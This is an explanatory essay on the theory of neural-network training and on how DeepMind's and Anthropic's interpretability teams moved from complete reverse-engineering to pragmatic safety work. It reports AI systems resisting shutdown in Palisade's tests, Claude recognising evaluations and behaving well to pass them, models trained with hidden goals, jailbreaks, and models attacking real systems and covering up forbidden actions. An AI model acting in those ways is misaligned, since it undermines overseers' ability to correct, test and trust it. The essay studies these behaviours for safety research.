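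Simon and colleagues call this theory "learning mechanics" and argue that parts of it already exist. They want laws that follow from the basic equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. Because researchers can measure anything they like in a network, Simon and colleagues see complexity as the main obstacle. A modern network has billions of interacting parameters, and no one has found a simple description of its data.

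One success concerns the learning rate. Imagine the error as a valley, with a single parameter *w* measuring the distance from the lowest point and *s* measuring how sharply the valley curves. The error is ½*sw*², its slope is *sw*, and one step of training gives

*w*(next) = *w* − η*sw* = (1 − η*s*)*w*

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies *w* by −0.5. The parameter jumps to the other side of the valley but lands closer to the bottom. With a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so the jumps grow. The boundary is a sharpness of 20, or 2/η in general.

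In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that when they calculated each step from the full set of training data, the sharpness of real networks in the most curved direction rose steadily to this boundary, then hovered near 2/η. This happened for every learning rate they tried. Later theorists explained why training doesn't diverge at that point. The valley's curvature varies, and the growing jumps push the network towards flatter ground, where it becomes stable again. No one has yet explained why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. Theorists have also not fully extended the explanation of stability to training that calculates each step from a small sample of the data, which is how developers train language models.

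Other laws follow from the architecture. A network with two weights in a row has the output *a* × *b* × input. Let *g* be the rate at which the error rises with the product *ab*. If the training steps are very small, *a* changes at the rate −*gb* and *b* at the rate −*ga*. Then *a*² and *b*² both change at the rate −2*gab*, so *a*² − *b*² stays constant.

Suppose training starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, so that *a*² − *b*² = 15, and the correct product is 56. Training will end at 8 and 7, the only positive pair that gives this product and keeps the difference of squares at 15. Other pairs, such as 56 and 1 or 14 and 4, give the same product but change the difference. The law that keeps the difference fixed comes from a symmetry, since doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves the output unchanged. Larger architectures have similar symmetries and similar laws, though ordinary training breaks these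 laws slightly and predictably.

The result most relevant to interpretability is that a design choice can determine whether a network forms new features at all. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. They multiplied the larger network's output by a fixed number. With a multiplier of 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and clustered around the directions that the three-neuron network used. With a multiplier of 30, the error still fell, but the weights hardly moved from their random starting values. Someone looking for learned features in this second case would find almost none, and could explain why only by looking at the network's design.

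Developers already use some of this work. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, so they would have to search for it again on a large model, which takes a lot of compute. Theorists worked out how to scale the learning rate and the starting weights with width so that the best setting stays nearly the same. Developers can now tune a small model and use the settings they find to train a large one.

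The theory is much less complete elsewhere. A model's error falls along a smooth curve, called a power law, as its size, data or computing power increases. If the exponent for size were 0.1, for example, each doubling of size would cut the error by about 7%. Developers rely on these curves to plan training, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents for realistic models. Simon and colleagues also list the formal definition of a feature among the open problems, so the physics-style approach hasn't yet produced the definition that interpretability researchers most obviously lack.

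### What physicists and biologists could offer each other

Simon and colleagues see learning mechanics as a complement to mechanistic interpretability. They want it to be the physics of neural networks, with interpretability as the biology and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals as the psychology. They doubt that mathematics alone could do the biologist's job, and suggest trying to write down a formula that tells pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. People invented deep learning because they couldn't write such a formula, and a law about the average curvature of the error contains no information about how dogs differ from cats.

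Theorists could help by examining assumptions that interpretability researchers often make: that features correspond to directions, that circuits occupy particular parts of a network, that any given feature matters on only a few inputs, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. Simon and colleagues want to know when these assumptions hold and whether they follow from the training process and the data. With an answer, researchers could predict where a sparse autoencoder, for example, is likely to fail. Simon and colleagues also want to explain why mechanisms form, and they quote Dobzhansky for the same purpose as Saphra does.

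In return, interpretability researchers give theorists specific findings to explain. One is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Researchers found such circuits in many language models, and theorists have since built simplified models to study how the circuits arise. Another finding comes from networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. These networks represent numbers as combinations of waves, and several groups have worked on a mathematical explanation. In both cases, researchers made the discovery by examining the insides of trained networks, and the theory came afterwards.

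Simon and colleagues also answer critics who think their theory is too far from real language models to be useful. They concede that a theory of a whole language model will take considerable time. Until then, they expect "local theories" of single components to be useful, as the theory for scaling the learning rate has been.

Laws about averages have a more serious limitation for safety, because many dangerous failures are narrow. An unusual wording may get a model to give instructions it would normally refuse, while every average over its billions of parameters stays almost the same. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because no single molecule matters much, but in a language model, a small group of neurons can determine whether the model replies that it doesn't recognize the name Michael Batkin.

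## How two laboratories scaled back the aim of complete explanation

If a small group of neurons can determine a model's answer, anyone who wants to be certain that the model is safe has to explain nearly all of it. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both once worked towards such an explanation. The history of cell biology had seemed encouraging, but biologists still can't fully explain any organism. By December 2026, both teams had turned to more modest aims.

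### Nanda's change of view

Neel Nanda, who once worked for Olah at Anthropic, now leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In a 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described how his expectations had changed. When he entered the field four or five years earlier, he had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable, but Olah's work on image networks suggested that researchers might learn what every neuron did and how they fitted together. Nanda then studied the weights of a small network trained on clock arithmetic and found an unexpected algorithm based on waves. He thought the larger project could easily fail but was worth trying.

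By 2025 he had concluded that the ambitious version "just hasn't worked out very well". He still called the field an attempt to be "the biology of AI" and, like Anthropic's team, compared training to evolution. But he now drew a more modest lesson from biology, that biologists do valuable work on organisms that may be too complex for anyone to understand completely.

Complete explanation is difficult partly because a model does many things at once. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model retrieves the fact, but the word "Jordan" or the fact that basketball is a common sport probably also makes "basketball" a more likely answer. Other mechanisms keep the answer in English. Nanda compared accounting for all of this to knowing a person so well that you could say they were talking 1% faster because they had slept half an hour less.

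Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Researchers would have to explain so much of the model that the unexplained part could not contain any deception. Explaining 99% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would still leave about 13,000 unexplained. Nanda doubts that any other method can provide this guarantee either, and says it would be like guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He now thinks interpretability has a high chance of bringing a medium benefit, whereas he previously saw a low chance of an enormous one.

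Nanda also warned that researchers easily become attached to one explanation when several fit. His example was the ROME editing method, and he compared a model's knowledge of facts to a database. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it gave directions to the tower by way of Rome, as if they had replaced the old record. But the edit may instead have added new records that outweighed the old one. That would explain why an edited model could answer "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born.

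He had the same doubt about "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and suggested renaming it "knowledge suppression". Shone and Dunlap later found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

### A model that seemed to protect itself

Nanda sorts interpretability research by risk and reward. Reverse-engineering a network neuron by neuron has the highest risk and potential reward. Applied interpretability, which solves present-day problems such as monitoring a model for misuse, is at the other end. He puts "model biology", the study of a model's higher-level properties, between the two. Its questions include whether a model has goals and why it did something strange. He recommends such questions partly because researchers can answer them with imprecise tools.

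"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" mostly treated biology as anatomy. Model biology in Nanda's sense is closer to the study of animal behaviour. Researchers can look inside the model, or just question it and read what it writes.

His main example began with a demonstration by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. A model had to solve ten easy maths problems on a computer. After the third, it learned that the computer would shut down when it requested the next one. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Safety researchers had warned for decades that AI systems might try to preserve themselves, and this model appeared to be doing so.

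Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a member of Nanda's team, investigated the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro, first by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. This included the reasoning that Gemini had been asked to solve ten problems and couldn't do so if the computer shut down. Sometimes it also included speculation that the odd script was the real puzzle. To test whether the instruction to solve the problems explained the behaviour, Rajamanoharan then added that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing them. With this change, Gemini always complied.

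Another variation separates the two explanations more clearly. The researchers told the model that they would delete it and replace it with a better one once it had finished the task, and asked it to let this happen. Interfering would have helped the model survive but not finish its work, and it didn't interfere. Nanda concluded that Gemini had been confused about which instruction took priority.

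The team never examined Gemini's activations, which Nanda called "slightly embarrassing" for the field's more elaborate techniques. The result may not hold for every model, since Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified instructions. The DeepMind team couldn't look inside those models, but suspected that training on programming tasks had made them treat the script as a puzzle to solve.

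A confused model can still do harm. Nanda argued that accidents and real conflicts of goals need different remedies, and that safety researchers will lose credibility if they raise the alarm over the wrong cases.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

DeepMind's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The team was making the autoencoders' reconstructions more accurate without knowing what any given level of accuracy would allow them to do. They learned more once they tested the autoencoders against simpler methods on practical tasks.

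One task was to detect harmful requests. Users sometimes disguise these with a jailbreak, a form of wording that gets a model to answer when it would normally refuse. A useful detector has to work on jailbreaks that were not among its training examples. The simple method was a linear probe, which calculates a score from a model's activations *h*:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Labelled examples determine the numbers *w* and *b*, and the probe flags a request when its score passes a threshold. The alternative was a classifier that used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team had expected this classifier to work better on unfamiliar inputs because people could see what it relied on. This was mostly wrong, and the autoencoders did worse than the probe on harmful requests.

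The probe worked because a jailbroken model still recognised harmful requests; the jailbreak interrupted the later step in which recognition normally leads to refusal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, put the probe's success rate at 99.9%. Nanda replied that this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. The probe detected harmful requests from users, whereas Wiblin had spoken of harmful intentions in the AI. Also, nobody had yet made much effort to evade such probes.

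Even a very accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of both harmful and harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would catch nearly all of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Probes are still attractive because they would add little to what Google spends on running Gemini.

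Sparse autoencoders also failed to beat a simple method when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend) had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But Claude had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the activations from one prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and calculated the difference:

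*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(real user)

When they subtracted this steering vector from Claude's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector might also have made Claude behave worse for reasons unrelated to testing, which Nanda's team thinks is unlikely but important to check.

Nanda concluded that sparse autoencoders perform worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but are more useful when researchers don't know what is happening in a model and need ideas.

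### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested autoencoders on a problem of that kind. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, and several teams of researchers competed to find it. Some of the teams could use a sparse autoencoder. Most teams found the goal, and a team with the autoencoder won. Nanda recounts that the winning team's member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work, so those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well.

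Unlike most interpretability experiments, the game had a known right answer. If a method helps people find a hidden goal sooner, it has some value even if its explanations miss details. But with only a few teams competing, it is impossible to tell how much of the winner's speed came from the tool and how much from the people. The researchers also had a dataset that included some of the documents used to train the hidden goal into the model. Nanda's team points out that some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search for suspicious documents. The team doubts that these solutions would work on a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself.

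### DeepMind's change of course

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team asked other interpretability researchers to do the same, though it still considered complete reverse-engineering one of several approaches worth trying.

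The team had been disappointed by progress on complete explanation, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and bigger dictionaries kept revealing concepts that smaller ones had missed. When researchers switched off part of a network, other parts compensated, which made the experiments hard to interpret. Meanwhile, models had started to behave in ways that safety researchers had only imagined, often while using tools and writing long chains of thought. Most existing methods worked poorly on such behaviour.

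Nanda and colleagues think networks have some legible structure that drives their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They think interpretability has succeeded with the legible part but made little progress on the rest.

They now want every project to include a "proxy task", a test on today's models that shows whether the work is helping with a larger goal. The auditing game is a possible proxy for the goal of catching a model with hidden aims. They advise researchers to try the simplest methods first. They also say that researchers who are following their curiosity instead should stop after about two weeks and look for a task that confirms what they think they have found.

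The post raises the objection that this is giving up. It answers "Maybe?" and concedes that technically it is, at least on complete reverse-engineering. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more limited improvements.

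Lindsey's team only partly follows DeepMind's advice. Its members usually explore a question freely and use objective tests only at the end. One project Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its usual character. Nanda's team admires this work but attributes some of its success to unusually good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

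### The argument from complex systems

DeepMind's team gave up on complete explanation after trying it, but some critics had thought the aim mistaken from the start. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* compared neural networks to the weather, living things and the human mind, all systems in which a huge number of parts influence one another through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Anthropic's team had cited the likeness to organisms as a reason to dissect models, but it made Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that dissection would explain them.

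They also argue that an advanced model is probably too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a paragraph could explain what the model does, a far smaller model would probably have been good enough. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

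To Hendrycks and Hiscott, past results seemed to confirm this. In 2021, researchers found that the sentences that strongly activated one neuron in BERT shared a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model involved in a single task, and those parts explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on interpretability research "roughly nonexistent".

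That verdict is too harsh, since the auditing game gave some evidence of a practical benefit. Nanda also mentions that Schut, Kim and colleagues extracted a concept from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught it to grandmasters, who said they had learned something new. He knows of no other case in which people have learned superhuman knowledge from a model in this way.

The argument from size counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but not against short explanations of particular behaviours. Doctors can trace sickle-cell disease to a change in one gene without explaining the rest of the patient. However, this point doesn't help much with rare failures, because Nanda and colleagues accept that their methods leave out the messy rules that may cause those failures.

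Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks and his collaborators also use it in their research. One of Hendrycks and Hiscott's arguments for it is that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. But other layers may be compensating, as in the Hydra effect.

The disagreement with DeepMind is narrower than it first appears, because probes and steering vectors, the simple methods that beat sparse autoencoders, also work with patterns across many neurons. A reader of the essay added that the two approaches can be combined. In the reader's study of a small language model, 13 of 15 features had no causal effect when tested one at a time, but some groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature.

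Others still expected much more from detailed study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in April 2025 that "MRI for AI" might be possible within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that a real MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. In October 2026, after DeepMind's change of course, Cammarata wrote that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability might be far better than he had feared. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters.

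### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think, at several levels of detail, and on how the effects of training carry over to new situations.

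Lindsey first cites present needs. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time, or what in the situation had led them to act that way. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will shape the way future models behave.

The team also worries that people will learn less from reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In 2025, Nanda guessed that chains of thought would remain useful for another one to three years. His team had explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its chain of thought. If the model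 had not written out its reasoning, they would have had to guess what to test or look for clues in its activations.
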